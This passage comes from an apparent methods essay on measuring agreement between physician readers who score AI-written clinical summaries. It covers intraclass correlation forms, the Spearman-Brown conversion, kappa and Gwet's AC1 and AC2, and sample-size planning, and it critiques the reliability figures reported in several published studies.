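Under Koo and Li's guideline, the form of the coefficient depends on whether the same readers scored every summary, whether those readers represent a larger group, whether the study uses one reader's score or an average across readers, and whether its claim requires agreement or only consistency.

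In a crossed design, where the same readers score every summary, researchers can separate differences in reader strictness from the remaining variation in scores and use ICC(2) or ICC(3). If each summary has its own set of readers, they can't separate the two and can only use ICC(1). Using ICC(1) on a crossed study usually makes the readers look less reliable than they are.

Many studies fall between these two. In the Dutch study by Mehri and colleagues, for example, two of eight readers scored each pair of summaries. *Updated Guidelines on Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, by ten Hove, Jorgensen and van der Ark, gives formulas for such designs. In these designs, even the ICC for consistency must count some of the variation in readers' strictness as error, because one summary may get two strict readers and another two lenient ones. This share is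 larger when the sets of readers overlap less between summaries.

With the variances from the example above and two readers per summary, the consistency of the average would be 0.94 if the same two readers scored every summary. It would be about 0.82 if each summary got two readers chosen at random from a pool of eight, and 0.79 if no two summaries shared a reader. Pingouin can't do this calculation because it needs a score from every reader for every summary. It can delete summaries with missing scores, but when only two of the eight readers score each summary, that would delete all of them.

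Statisticians call readers "random" if they represent a larger group, such as hospitalists in general, and "fixed" if they are the only readers of interest. Shrout and Fleiss linked agreement to random readers and consistency to fixed ones. McGraw and Wong (1996), in *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients*, separated the choice between random and fixed readers from the choice between agreement and consistency, which brought the number of forms to ten. Several of the ten share a formula. Koo and Li point out that a two-way ICC for agreement has the same value whether the readers are random or fixed, and only the conclusions that researchers can draw from it differ.

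ten Hove and colleagues argue that researchers should almost never treat readers as fixed. Even the judges of the US Supreme Court, they say, are a sample of the people who could do the job, since the court's membership changes over time. Five colleagues who happened to be free are also a sample, although not a random one, so it is risky to assume that other doctors would score like them. This argument is convincing for studies of AI-written summaries. A hospital that reads such a study wants to know how its own doctors would judge the summaries, and those doctors were almost certainly not in the study.

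Shrout and Fleiss's formula for the average of fixed readers is correct only if no reader has a special liking or dislike for particular summaries. This assumption is hard to believe when readers score conciseness, because specialists' preferences differ so much.

**Agreement or consistency.** Shrout and Fleiss report that John Bartko argued that reliability between readers should always mean agreement. They replied that consistency can be enough when a researcher correlates the readers' average scores with another measurement. If the same readers score everything, a strict reader lowers every average by the same amount, which doesn't change the correlation.

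The same reasoning applies when every reader scores both the model's and the physicians' summaries from 1 to 5 and the researchers report the difference. Reader B scores both about a point lower, so the difference stays the same. But if the hospital will accept only summaries that score at least 3, a strict reader can change which ones pass, and the researchers need an ICC for agreement.

Comparative ratings also call for agreement, not just consistency. On a scale from −10 to 10, a reader who scores 3 points higher than a colleague on every pair favors the model more, rather than being more lenient in the usual sense. If their averages are 2 and −1, their scores are perfectly consistent, but they disagree about which author is better.

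The choice between the single-reader ICC and the average-reader ICC depends on how people will use the scores. A hospital that plans to have one doctor check each summary needs the single-reader ICC, even if five doctors took part in the study. If the study reports only the average of its five readers' scores, the average-reader ICC describes the reliability of those averages.

These are the forms that fit some common claims, assuming a crossed design unless the table says otherwise:

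| Claim | Suitable form |
|---|---|
| Any similar doctor would give this summary about the same score | ICC(2,1) |
| A panel's average shows whether a summary meets a fixed standard | ICC(2,k) |
| One doctor can rank the summaries reliably | ICC(3,1) formula |
| The panel's averages can be correlated with an automatic score | ICC(3,k) formula |
| One score is reliable although every summary had different readers | ICC(1,1) |

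The table uses the word "formula" for the two consistency forms because researchers can follow McGraw and Wong in using the same arithmetic when the readers are a sample. McGraw and Wong write these forms as ICC(C,1) and ICC(C,k), where C stands for consistency.

Researchers often don't report which version of the ICC they used. *A critical analysis of test-retest reliability in instrument validation studies*, a review of questionnaires for cancer patients in palliative care, found that none of the studies that correctly used an ICC stated the version. Koo and Li recommend that researchers report the software, the model, the confidence interval, whether the ICC is for one reader or the average of several, and whether it measures agreement or consistency.

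### From the average back to one reader

Averaging makes scores more reliable because the readers' individual errors partly cancel out. If the errors are independent, the average of k readers has only 1/k of the error variance of a single reader, while the real differences between summaries stay the same size. The Spearman-Brown formula follows from this:

average-reader ICC = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

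Here r is the single-reader ICC. In the example, ICC(2,1) is 0.654, so the average of three readers has a reliability of 3 × 0.654 / (1 + 2 × 0.654), or 0.85. This matches ICC(2,3) in the table above. Researchers can also use the formula to estimate how many readers a new study needs.

The inverse formula recovers the reliability of one reader from a published average-reader ICC, written R:

single-reader ICC = R / (k − (k − 1) × R)

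In a large panel, the average rating can be much more reliable than a single reader's rating. Shrout and Fleiss describe a 1972 study by Bayes in which 30 observers rated how warm 15 people seemed. Bayes correctly reported a reliability of 0.90 for the average rating, but then drew conclusions about individual observers. The reliability of a single observer's ratings, which the article didn't report, was below 0.30 (about 0.23 by the inverse formula). Shrout and Fleiss advise publishing both figures in such cases.

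Almost any average rating looks reliable if enough people contribute to it. In *Measuring how motivation affects information quality assessment*, 265 people rated the accuracy of six items. The single-reader ICC for agreement was 0.31, while the average-reader ICC for consistency was 0.99.

Even with two readers, it matters whether a study reports the ICC for one reader or for the average of both. In *A Method to Automate the Discharge Summary Hospital Course for Neurology Patients*, Hartman, Bapat and colleagues (2023) had two physicians score 50 accounts of hospital stays, half of them written by a computer. They reported an ICC of 0.73 for factual accuracy and described it as a measure of consistency from a two-way random model, but didn't say whether it was for one physician or the average of both. One physician's reliability was only 0.57 if the reported ICC was for the average, whereas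 the average had a reliability of 0.84 if it was for one physician.

### One reader in the ten-physician study

The inverse Spearman-Brown formula turns Van Veen and colleagues' ICCs, which are for the average of five readers, into these approximate values for one reader, calculated from their table:

| Task | Completeness: five readers → one | Correctness: five readers → one | Conciseness: five readers → one |
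|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology reports | 0.45 → 0.14 | 0.58 → 0.22 | 0.48 → 0.16 |
| Patient questions | 0.67 → 0.29 | 0.31 → 0.08 | 0.21 → 0.05 |
| Progress notes | 0.77 → 0.40 | 0.74 → 0.36 | 0.42 → 0.13 |
| Overall | 0.63 → 0.25 | 0.56 → 0.20 | 0.38 → 0.11 |

Only about a quarter of the variation in a single physician's scores for overall completeness came from real differences between the pairs of summaries. The rest came from the physician's own leanings, opinions about particular pairs, and chance. For the conciseness of patient questions, real differences accounted for about a twentieth of the variation.

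The figures for individual tasks are more trustworthy than the overall ones. In each task, the same five readers scored every pair, so k is 5. But no group of readers scored all three tasks, and Van Veen and colleagues don't explain how they combined the tasks. Using k = 5 for the overall figures is a reasonable assumption, since no pair had more than five readers.

Which form of the ICC they used is also unclear. They describe it as a mean-rating, two-way mixed-effects model with "fixed agreement", which isn't a standard term. They cite Koo and Li, whose sample wording for a research article is nearly identical but has "absolute-agreement" instead. If "fixed" was a slip for "absolute", the figures measure absolute agreement, and the formula is the same as for ICC(2,k).

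Van Veen and colleagues may instead have reported ICC(3,k), which measures consistency. They used Pingouin, which calculates all six of Shrout and Fleiss's forms at once and labels each row. No row is called "fixed agreement". The closest match is "Average fixed raters", which is the label for ICC(3,k) in the Pingouin source code.

Pingouin's labels are easy to misread. A user who wants absolute agreement in a crossed study needs the row called "Average random raters", not "Average raters absolute", which is ICC(1,k) and is meant for studies where every summary has different readers. The documentation also describes ICC2 as removing differences between the readers' averages, although the code counts those differences as error. The description comes from the manual for an R package, and the same sentence appears on the Personality Project's *ICC* page.

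The published averages and standard deviations can be used to estimate how much the choice between agreement and consistency matters. For the completeness scores on radiology reports, the squares of the five readers' standard deviations add up to 121.4, which must equal BMS + 4 × EMS. If the published 0.45 measures consistency, EMS is 0.55 times BMS, so BMS is about 37.9 and EMS about 20.9. The readers' averages, which range from 0.8 to 4.7, give a JMS of about 268. The formula for ICC(2,k) then gives an agreement of 0.42.

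The same calculation for the other eight combinations of task and quality gives differences of about 0.02 or less. The readers differed in how much they favored the model, but they differed much more in their opinions of particular pairs, and that disagreement counts as error in both forms. The unclear label therefore hardly affects how we should interpret the study. Mistaking the reliability of the five readers' average for that of a single reader would matter far more, because it would replace 0.14 with 0.45.

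The average-reader ICC can fall when a reader is added, even if the order of the pairs doesn't change. Reader 4, the hospitalist, answered "neither" on correctness for all 100 patient questions. The published ICC, which includes this reader, is 0.31. If it measures consistency, the ICC for the other four readers alone would have been 0.33. Reader 4's answers all count as zero, so including them shrinks every pair's average by a fifth and leaves the pairs in the same order. The ICC still falls because the formula treats readers as interchangeable, and a fifth such reader should have made the average more reliable.

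An ICC can't exceed 1, but its lower limit depends on the version. With five readers, the single-reader ICC for consistency can't fall below −0.25, while the average-reader version has no lower limit. Shrout and Fleiss note that the average-reader version is the same as Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of questionnaire reliability, and Pingouin's documentation gives alpha's range as negative infinity to one. Van Veen and colleagues are therefore wrong about the lower limit when they give the range of their ICCs as −1 to 1, like that of an ordinary correlation.

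Readers who scored at random would get an ICC of about zero on average, so a positive ICC shows at most that readers did better than random scoring. The researchers' claim that their positive ICCs affirm the reliability of the scores goes further than this.

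## When is agreement between readers good enough?

Researchers often interpret an ICC by looking it up on a scale of verbal labels. Two scales are in common use, one from Koo and Li and an older one that the psychologist Domenic Cicchetti published in 1994. They give different labels to many of the same values:

| ICC | Koo and Li | Cicchetti |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.40 | Poor | Poor |
| 0.40 to 0.49 | Poor | Fair |
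| 0.50 to 0.59 | Moderate | Fair |
| 0.60 to 0.74 | Moderate | Good |
| 0.75 to 0.89 | Good | Excellent |
| 0.90 and above | Excellent | Excellent |

In the ten-physician study, Van Veen and colleagues reported an ICC of 0.63 for overall completeness, which is moderate on Koo and Li's scale and good on Cicchetti's. Their highest ICC, 0.77 for completeness on progress notes, is good on Koo and Li's scale and excellent on Cicchetti's.

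### What the labels leave out

The number of readers behind an ICC can matter more than the choice of scale. The ICC of 0.63 is for the average of five readers. The ICC for one reader is 0.25, which is poor on both scales. With 20 similar readers, the ICC for the average would have been about 0.87.

The ICC is more precise when readers score more summaries. By the standard formula for consistency, an average-reader ICC of 0.63 from five readers and 100 summaries has a 95 percent confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.73. With 20 summaries, the interval would be about 0.29 to 0.84, which spans poor to good on Koo and Li's scale and poor to excellent on Cicchetti's. Koo and Li therefore advise researchers to label the whole interval instead of the single estimate. This can change the rating, as in *Automated Brief Hospital Course Summarization in Cardiac Surgery*, where most estimates were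 moderate but several intervals began at 0.34 or lower.

Koo and Li also attached conditions that people who cite their labels rarely mention. They suggest at least three readers and at least 30 varied cases, and they stress that no standard values for acceptable reliability exist. *Intraclass Correlation & Multivariate Analysis*, a textbook chapter by the statistician Kilem Gwet, also notes the lack of an accepted standard before discussing their scale.

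Whether agreement is good enough depends on how people will use the scores. Suppose scores on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, and the single-reader ICC is 0.57. One reader's score then has a typical error of √(1 − 0.57), or about 0.66 points, so a summary whose true score is 4 will often get a 3 or a 5. The average of five readers has a typical error of about 0.29 points. That may be precise enough to rank summaries roughly, but one reader's score would be a poor basis for deciding whether a summary is safe to send.

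### Why varied summaries produce higher coefficients

An ICC falls when the summaries are more alike, even if the readers are just as careful. If the real differences between summaries have a variance of 1.0 and the noise has a variance of 0.5, the single-reader ICC is 1.0 / 1.5, or 0.67. If the noise stays the same but the standard deviation of the real differences halves, their variance falls to 0.25 and the ICC falls to 0.25 / 0.75, or 0.33.

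The ICC therefore depends on how much the summaries differ in quality as well as on how carefully the readers score them. Even careful readers can produce a low ICC if the summaries are all about equally good, and including some very poor summaries can raise it.

*Development and Validation of the Provider Documentation Summarization Quality Instrument* reports an ICC of 0.867 for its scoring form, the PDSQI-9. But half of its 200 summaries came from smaller models that the researchers told to make mistakes, and GPT-4o wrote the rest from random mixtures of good and bad instructions.

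A hospital that tests a single product will probably see much less variation between summaries. If its summaries varied half as much and its readers were just as consistent, the 0.867 would fall to about 0.62, almost the same as Van Veen and colleagues' figure for completeness.

The results for individual attributes show a similar effect. The third column below is calculated from the published ICCs, which are for the average of five readers:

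| Attribute | ICC, five readers | ICC, one reader | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cited | 0.947 | 0.78 | 0.765 |
| Succinct | 0.911 | 0.67 | 0.663 |
| Thorough | 0.793 | 0.43 | 0.421 |
| Organized | 0.792 | 0.43 | 0.400 |
| Accurate | 0.791 | 0.43 | 0.394 |
| Useful | 0.751 | 0.38 | 0.348 |
| Synthesized | 0.611 | 0.24 | 0.308 |
| Comprehensible | 0.500 | 0.17 | 0.146 |
| Overall | 0.867 | 0.57 | 0.575 |

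"Comprehensible" has the lowest ICC. The models wrote clearly even with bad instructions, so no summary got a 1 and half of its scores were 5s. "Cited" has the highest ICC, and the middle half of its scores ran from 1 to 5. The difference may also be partly because missing citations are easier to see than muddled writing.

The researchers present strong reliability (0.867) and moderate agreement (an overall Krippendorff's alpha of 0.575) as separate findings, but most of the difference comes from averaging five readers. The 0.867 is the ICC for the five-reader average, while alpha measures how far individual readers' scores agree, so it should be compared with the single-reader ICC. Those two measures are close for nearly every attribute, and the overall values are 0.57 for the single-reader ICC and 0.575 for alpha.

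### An implausibly narrow interval

The published confidence interval for the value of 0.867 is 0.867 to 0.868. With five readers, an interval that narrow would require well over 100,000 summaries. The researchers had planned their sample for a precision of 0.1, about a hundred times coarser.

The same table also lists Cronbach's alpha for each attribute, with more believable intervals. Alpha is mathematically the same as the average-reader ICC for consistency, and the two coefficients match for seven of the eight attributes. The exception is "synthesized", which readers could skip, so the two calculations may have handled missing scores differently. Yet for "accurate", the interval is 0.790 to 0.793 for the ICC and 0.724 to 0.845 for alpha.

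The standard formula for five readers and 117 summaries, a number mentioned elsewhere in the article, reproduces the Cronbach intervals almost exactly. The ICC intervals are evidently wrong, although the article doesn't contain enough detail to show why. The ICC estimate of 0.867 may be sound, but for an overall score based on the same 117 summaries, its interval would be about 0.82 to 0.90.

### When nearly every score is a 5

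Good summaries often get nearly uniform scores. In the emergency handoff study by Hartman and colleagues, 136 of the 150 correctness scores for physicians' notes were fives. An invented example shows what such a ceiling effect does to measures of agreement. Two readers score 100 summaries for correctness:

| | Reader 2 gives a 5 | Reader 2 gives a 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reader 1 gives a 5 | 94 | 3 |
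| Reader 1 gives a 4 | 3 | 0 |

The two readers give the same score to 94 percent of the summaries, but they never agree on which ones are worse than the rest. The mean square for summaries is 0.0285 and the residual mean square is 0.0303, so the single-reader ICC for consistency is (0.0285 − 0.0303) / (0.0285 + 0.0303), or about −0.03.

An ICC calculated from scores like these depends on a handful of summaries. If only a few scores had changed, so that both readers gave a 4 to the same four summaries and each gave a 4 to a different fifth summary, the ICC would have been 0.79.

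Cohen's kappa, a common measure of agreement for two readers, gives nearly the same result as the ICC. It subtracts the agreement we would expect by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Each reader scores 97 percent of the summaries 5 and the rest 4. If they assigned these scores at random, they would agree on 0.97 × 0.97 + 0.03 × 0.03 = 0.9418 of the summaries. Their observed agreement is 0.94, so kappa is (0.94 − 0.9418) / (1 − 0.9418), or about −0.03.

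Gwet's AC1 has the same form as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. Gwet assumed that readers match by luck only when they are guessing, and that they guess less when most scores fall into one category. The estimate adds up p × (1 − p) for each category, where p is the share of scores in it, and divides the total by the number of categories minus one. With two categories, this is 2 × 0.97 × 0.03, or 0.058, and AC1 is (0.94 − 0.058) / (1 − 0.058), or 0.94. Using all five points of the scale also gives 0.94. As *High Agreement and High Prevalence* explains, this estimate of chance cannot exceed 0.5, whereas kappa's can approach 1.

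### What the other coefficients correct for

Kappa and AC1 treat a 4 and a 1 as equally wrong if the other reader gave a 5. Several other coefficients give partial credit for near misses. This table shows what each one does and its value in the example above:

| Coefficient | What it corrects for | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Nothing | 0.94 |
| Cohen's kappa | Chance matches, based on how often each reader uses each score | −0.03 |
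| Weighted kappa | The same, with partial credit for near misses | −0.03 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Chance disagreement, for any number of readers, with gaps in the grid allowed | −0.03 |
| Gwet's AC1 | Chance matches, which it assumes are rare when scores are uneven | 0.94 |
| Gwet's AC2 | The same, with partial credit for near misses | 0.996 |

Weighted kappa is the usual choice when two readers score on an ordered scale. It doesn't help in the example because the readers use only two neighboring scores, so giving partial credit for near misses raises observed and chance agreement together and leaves kappa unchanged. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It can also take the order of the scores into account.

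AC2 is so high here because the value assumes quadratic weights, a common choice that gives a one-point difference on a five-point scale 94 percent of the credit for an exact match. Two readers who never differ by more than a point will almost always get a high AC2 if most of their scores are at the top of the scale.

In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients* (2026), seven residents scored summaries of 31 calls about patients with heart attacks, with two residents per summary. The two residents gave the same score in 153 of 248 comparisons (62 percent), but the average weighted kappa was only 0.19. Kappa for individual pairs of residents ranged from −0.23 to 1, probably in part because each resident scored only eight or nine summaries.

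Landis and Koch labelled kappa values from 0.41 to 0.60 moderate and those from 0.61 to 0.80 substantial. They acknowledged that these boundaries were arbitrary, as *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying these labels to AC1, because its values aren't comparable with kappa's.

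A German study of discharge summaries written by physicians shows how far the coefficients can diverge. Bentheim, Fehring and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Physician Discharge Summaries*, had five physicians score 20 summaries on a new form:

| Part of the form | Krippendorff's alpha | Gwet's AC2 |
|---|---|---|
| Medical content | 0.49 | 0.72 |
| Structure and organization | 0.28 | 0.78 |
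| Language and clarity | 0.02 | 0.88 |
| Overall | 0.45 | 0.76 |

The two coefficients rank the three parts in opposite orders. Language and clarity scored highest, averaging 87 percent of the maximum, and the scores varied little between summaries. The readers agreed that the writing was good but agreed very little about which summaries were better written. Bentheim and colleagues suggest that the form may need more distinct scoring anchors, and they don't treat the high AC2 as proof of reliability.

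### Readers who miss rare errors

The main objection to AC1 is that it can be high even when readers miss uncommon mistakes. Suppose the six summaries that got a 4 in the invented example all contain a wrong dose. Each reader found a different three of the six, yet AC1 is still 0.94.

Two people who scored at random, giving a 5 to 97 percent of summaries and a 4 to the rest, would also get an AC1 of about 0.94 on average. Two readers who gave everything a 5 without opening the source notes would get a perfect AC1 of 1. Kappa and the ICC would be undefined for them, because both formulas would divide zero by zero.

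Kappa can understate how well readers did. If all 100 summaries were correct and the six scores of 4 were quibbles about wording, the readers did their job well, but their kappa was still −0.03. No coefficient can distinguish between these situations, because the table of scores is the same in each.

Calculating agreement separately for each score is more informative. Gwet recommended this in *Statistical Methods For Inter-Rater Reliability Assessment* (2002) for researchers who want to know how well readers agree on positive and negative findings. In the example, when one reader gives a 5, the other does too 97 percent of the time, but when one gives a 4, the other never does.

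The Dutch study by Mehri and colleagues contains a real case that is almost identical. Of the 292 physicians' summaries, the two readers disagreed over whether to trust 13 in routine care and jointly rejected none. Of the model's 292, they disagreed over 34 and jointly rejected 9. These coefficients are calculated from those counts, using a version of kappa that treats the two readers as interchangeable:

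| | Physicians' summaries | Model's summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 95.5% | 88.4% |
| Kappa | −0.02 | 0.28 |
| AC1 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Rejections shared by both readers | 0 of 13 | 18 of 52 |

The readers agreed more about the physicians' summaries by AC1, but more about the model's by kappa. The last row shows that when one reader rejected a summary by the model, the other also rejected it about a third of the time. The other reader agreed with none of the 13 rejections of physicians' summaries, so these may have been matters of taste or problems that only one reader noticed.

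### Why published figures differ so much

Mehri and colleagues measured agreement on the quality scores with AC2, because most scores were near the top of the scale and only two of the eight readers scored each pair. For the model's summaries, AC2 was 0.74 for completeness, 0.93 for correctness and 0.88 for conciseness. For the physicians' summaries, it was 0.88, 0.94 and 0.86. (The interval printed beside the first of these, 0.92 to 0.96, doesn't contain 0.88 and is the same as the one for correctness, so it is probably a copying error.)

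The high agreement figures for correctness are weak evidence that readers checked the facts reliably. Almost all the scores were high, which tends to raise AC2, and readers couldn't check plausible claims without the full patient records. Mehri and colleagues point out that family doctors often receive summaries without the records too. That is a fair defense of the trust question, but it doesn't support the correctness scores. The missing records also make the finding that readers saw no hallucinations much less reassuring.

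Their choice of AC2 is defensible, but they could have published an ICC as well. They divided the cases into four equal subsets among eight readers, which suggests that a fixed pair read each subset. If so, each subset was a small crossed study of 73 cases.

An earlier study from the same research group reported one of the field's highest agreement figures. In *Quality and efficiency of integrating customised large language model-generated summaries*, Schoonbeek, Workum and colleagues (2025) compared a model's summaries of 50 patient records with summaries written by 42 physicians for the study. Ten other physicians rated the summaries blind on five-point scales. The abstract reports an ICC of 0.975 and describes it as excellent, but doesn't specify which form of ICC was used or whether the value applies to one reader or to the average of ten.

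An ICC of 0.975 is hard to believe if it is for one reader. If the scores had a standard deviation of 1, two readers would have to give identical scores to about 95 percent of the summaries and differ by one point on the rest. The hospitalists in the New York study by Small and colleagues gave matching answers less than half the time. If the figure is for the average of ten readers, the single-reader ICC is about 0.80, which is still unusually high but possible.

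A Flemish study provides enough detail to work out the missing information. In *Expert Evaluation and Consensus on GPT-4o Summaries of Clinical Letters* (Deschepper, 2026), 31 clinicians each evaluated GPT-4o's summaries of the same 30 discharge letters, adapted from real ones. For each summary, they answered 61 yes-or-no questions about layout and 33 about content, then gave an overall score from 1 to 4.

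The ICC was 0.945 for all the questions together, while the median kappa between two clinicians was only 0.36. Deschepper attributes much of this gap to the high prevalence of "yes" answers, arguing that such an imbalance lowers kappa and inflates the ICC. The study's prevalence index is the difference between the shares of "yes" and "no" answers, and runs from 0 for an even split to 1 when all the answers are the same. It was 0.768 for layout, where 88.4 percent of answers were "yes" and 11.6 percent were "no", and 0.55 for content.

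The number of readers explains the gap better. Deschepper doesn't say which form of the ICC the study used, but if 0.945 is for the average of all 31 clinicians, the figure for one clinician is 0.36, the same as the median kappa. On the same assumption, the ICC of 0.908 for the content questions converts to 0.24 for one clinician. Fleiss' kappa, a version of kappa for more than two readers, was also 0.240 for whether each content item was acceptable.

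These matches would be a remarkable coincidence if the ICCs were for a single reader. Kappa and the single-reader ICC are nearly the same calculation for yes-or-no answers, so a lopsided distribution of answers affects both in much the same way, as the ceiling example shows.

The average of the 31 clinicians' overall scores was fairly reliable, with an ICC of 0.776. The same conversion gives an ICC of only 0.10 for a single clinician, which means that one clinician's overall score barely predicted a colleague's. This weakens Deschepper's conclusion, based on the 0.776, that the clinicians had similar general impressions of the summaries. One model wrote all the summaries from one prompt, and nearly 70 percent of the scores were "good" or "very good", so there may have been few real differences to detect.

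The conversions put the published ICCs on a common footing:

| Study | Published ICC | Readers averaged | ICC for one reader (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van Veen and colleagues, completeness | 0.63 | 5 | 0.25 |
| PDSQI-9, overall | 0.867 | 5 | 0.57 |
| Schoonbeek and colleagues | 0.975 | 10 (assumed) | 0.80 |
| Deschepper, all questions | 0.945 | 31 (inferred) | 0.36 |
| Deschepper, overall score | 0.776 | 31 (inferred) | 0.10 |

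Even these single-reader figures depend on what the readers were scoring, so they don't rank readers by how careful they were. The PDSQI-9 summaries included deliberately bad ones. The Flemish figure for all questions reflects whether clinicians agreed on which items were right, including simple ones such as whether a section was present, so much of the variation comes from differences between questions. Van Veen and colleagues asked readers to compare two summaries that were often about equally good, which is a harder test.

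Some disagreement in the Flemish study came from the instructions. Agreement on content was lowest for medication, partly because clinicians interpreted "show temporary medication" in different ways. One letter listed vitamin D on admission but not at discharge, and GPT-4o marked it "unchanged". Clinicians disagreed about whether this was a hallucination. Clearer definitions would probably resolve such cases better than adding readers would.

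### What a report of agreement should state

Researchers should report the exact form of the ICC and, for each quality, the following, with separate figures for the model's and the physicians' summaries. Combining a good set of summaries with a much worse one would raise the ICC simply by increasing the spread of scores.

- How many readers and summaries there were, how many readers scored each summary, and whether they had the source notes
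- The ICC for one reader and for the average, with confidence intervals
- How many times readers gave each score, and whether any summaries were bad on purpose
- The percentage of exact matches and, if the scores bunch at one end, both AC1 or AC2 and a kappa or Krippendorff's alpha, with any weights used
- For serious errors, how many summaries at least one reader marked and how many of those a second reader also marked

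The confidence intervals should also allow for cases that aren't independent. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026), three physicians judged 50 language model answers to 33 prompts. Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, so Afrasyab resampled whole prompts to calculate the intervals. A study with several summaries of the same patient should likewise resample patients rather than individual summaries. Afrasyab also reported AC1 alongside kappa because one label was much more common than the other.

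An adequate report can be short. This one describes an invented study:

Five hospitalists with access to the source notes each scored the same 100 model-written summaries for correctness from 1 to 5. No summary was deliberately altered. The intraclass correlation for absolute agreement was 0.28 for a single reader's score (ICC(2,1), 95% CI 0.19 to 0.38) and 0.66 for the average of five readers' scores (ICC(2,5), 95% CI 0.54 to 0.76). Of the 500 scores, 290 were fives, 140 fours, 50 threes, 15 twos and 5 ones. Pairs of readers gave the same score 52 percent of the time. At least one reader marked a major error in 14 summaries, and at least two did so in 5 of them.

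## How many readers and how many summaries are needed?

The numbers needed depend on what a study is meant to estimate. Five readers and about 90 summaries are enough to measure agreement between readers fairly precisely. The same study may give only a rough estimate of how much better or worse the model is than physicians, because that estimate also depends on which five readers took part. Measuring how often a model makes a dangerous mistake takes hundreds of summaries, however many readers there are.

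### Readers needed for a reliable average

Some analyses use the average score of each individual summary, for example to find the worst ones or to test an automatic score against the readers. The number of readers then depends on the single-reader ICC. The Spearman-Brown formula gives these figures:

| Single-reader ICC | 3 readers | 5 readers | 9 readers | Readers needed for 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
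| 0.11 | 0.27 | 0.38 | 0.53 | 25 |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.75 | 9 |
| 0.40 | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.86 | 5 |
| 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 3 |

The first two rows match the overall results of Van Veen and colleagues for conciseness and completeness. A team would need about 25 doctors to make average conciseness scores as reliable as average completeness scores from nine doctors. Rewriting the definition of conciseness would probably be cheaper. If a better definition raised the single-reader ICC from 0.11 to 0.25, the team would need 16 fewer doctors.

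A low ICC matters less if the researchers only want the average over all the summaries, because one reader's unusual score for one summary has little effect on an average over 100. A reader's general preference for the model's summaries doesn't average out as more summaries are added, so the overall difference needs its own calculation.

### Summaries needed to measure agreement

Researchers can choose the number of summaries so that the confidence interval for the ICC is narrow enough to be useful. *Reliability and Usability Analysis of an Embedded System Capable of Evaluating Balance*, a study of a modified Wii Balance Board, uses a common formula for this. With the symbols used here for summaries and readers, it is:

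n = 1 + 8 × z² × (1 − r)² × (1 + (k − 1) × r)² / (k × (k − 1) × w²)

Here n is the number of summaries, k the number of readers, r the expected single-reader ICC and w the full width of the interval. For a 95 percent interval, z is 1.96. The balance study expected an ICC of 0.70 from three examiners and wanted a width of 0.25, which gave 43 participants. (The exact result is 43.5, so 44 would have been safer.)

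For an expected ICC of 0.25 and a width of 0.2, or about 0.15 to 0.35, the formula gives these numbers:

| Readers | Summaries | Total scores |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 339 | 678 |
| 3 | 164 | 492 |
| 5 | 88 | 440 |
| 10 | 52 | 520 |

Two readers are a poor choice for measuring agreement because they provide only one comparison per summary, while five provide ten. With more than five readers, the total workload starts to rise again. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many summaries, so five readers would need 347 summaries for a width of 0.1.

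The formula works for consistency, but absolute agreement is harder to estimate precisely because the readers are a small sample of possible readers. In *Confidence Intervals and Sample Size for the ICC in Two‐Way ANOVA Models*, Mondal, Candel and colleagues (2025) simulated studies in which readers varied in strictness to different degrees. They assumed an ICC of 0.7, five readers and a target confidence interval width of 0.2. When the variance in strictness was a tenth of the remaining variance, the study needed between 53 and about 185 cases, depending on how they calculated the interval.

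When the variance in strictness was twice the remaining variance, five readers were too few even with unlimited cases. The interval was still at least 0.42 wide, because five people can't show how much strictness varies among doctors in general. The ten-physician study was close to the easier situation: the published averages and standard deviations give a ratio of about 0.12 between the two variances for radiology report completeness scores. Mondal and colleagues provide a free app for these calculations, which is useful because their published tables start at an ICC of 0.7, well above the usual value for a single reader of summaries.

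A team may instead want to show that agreement exceeds some minimum. *Sample size determination for hypothesis testing on the intraclass correlation coefficient* (Mondal, Cassese and colleagues, 2025) treats this as a separate problem, in which researchers choose the minimum, the value they expect and the chance of success they want. The required sample size grows quickly as the minimum gets closer to the expected value. In an example from *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, two raters measure the size of the spleen, and the study needs 260 observations to have an 80 percent chance of showing that the ICC is above 0.60 when it is really 0.70.

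### How precise is the difference between model and physician?

Suppose every reader compares the same pairs of summaries on the scale from −10 to 10, and the researchers report the overall average. Chance affects that average in three ways. The sample may contain unusually favorable cases, the readers may happen to like the model's style, and individual readers may have odd opinions of individual pairs. The variance of the average is the sum of three terms:

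variance of the average = case variance / n + reader variance / k + remainder / (n × k)

The standard error is the square root of the variance of the study's average. It is the typical distance between that average and the one a very large study would find.

The formula also works for absolute ratings if the researchers first subtract each reader's score for the physician's summary from that reader's score for the model's. This cancels out the reader's general strictness, so the reader variance measures how much readers differ in favoring the model.

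For completeness on radiology reports, the averages, standard deviations and ICC that Van Veen and colleagues published imply a case variance of about 3.41, a reader variance of 2.47 and a remainder of 20.9, if the ICC measures consistency. With 100 cases and five readers, the terms are:

- Cases: 3.41 / 100 = 0.034
- Readers: 2.47 / 5 = 0.494
- Remainder: 20.9 / 500 = 0.042

The three terms add up to 0.570, so the standard error is about 0.75 points. The readers account for 87 percent of the variance, although their variance is the smallest of the three before division, because the study divides it by only 5, compared with 100 for the case variance and 500 for the remainder.

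The same calculation for completeness on progress notes gives a case variance of about 19, a remainder of 28 and a reader variance of essentially zero. The five hospitalists' averages, from 2.0 to 3.4, differed no more than chance would produce. This changes which purchase is better:

| Design | Standard error, radiology reports | Standard error, progress notes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 cases, 5 readers | 0.75 | 0.50 |
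| 200 cases, 5 readers | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| 100 cases, 10 readers | 0.55 | 0.47 |

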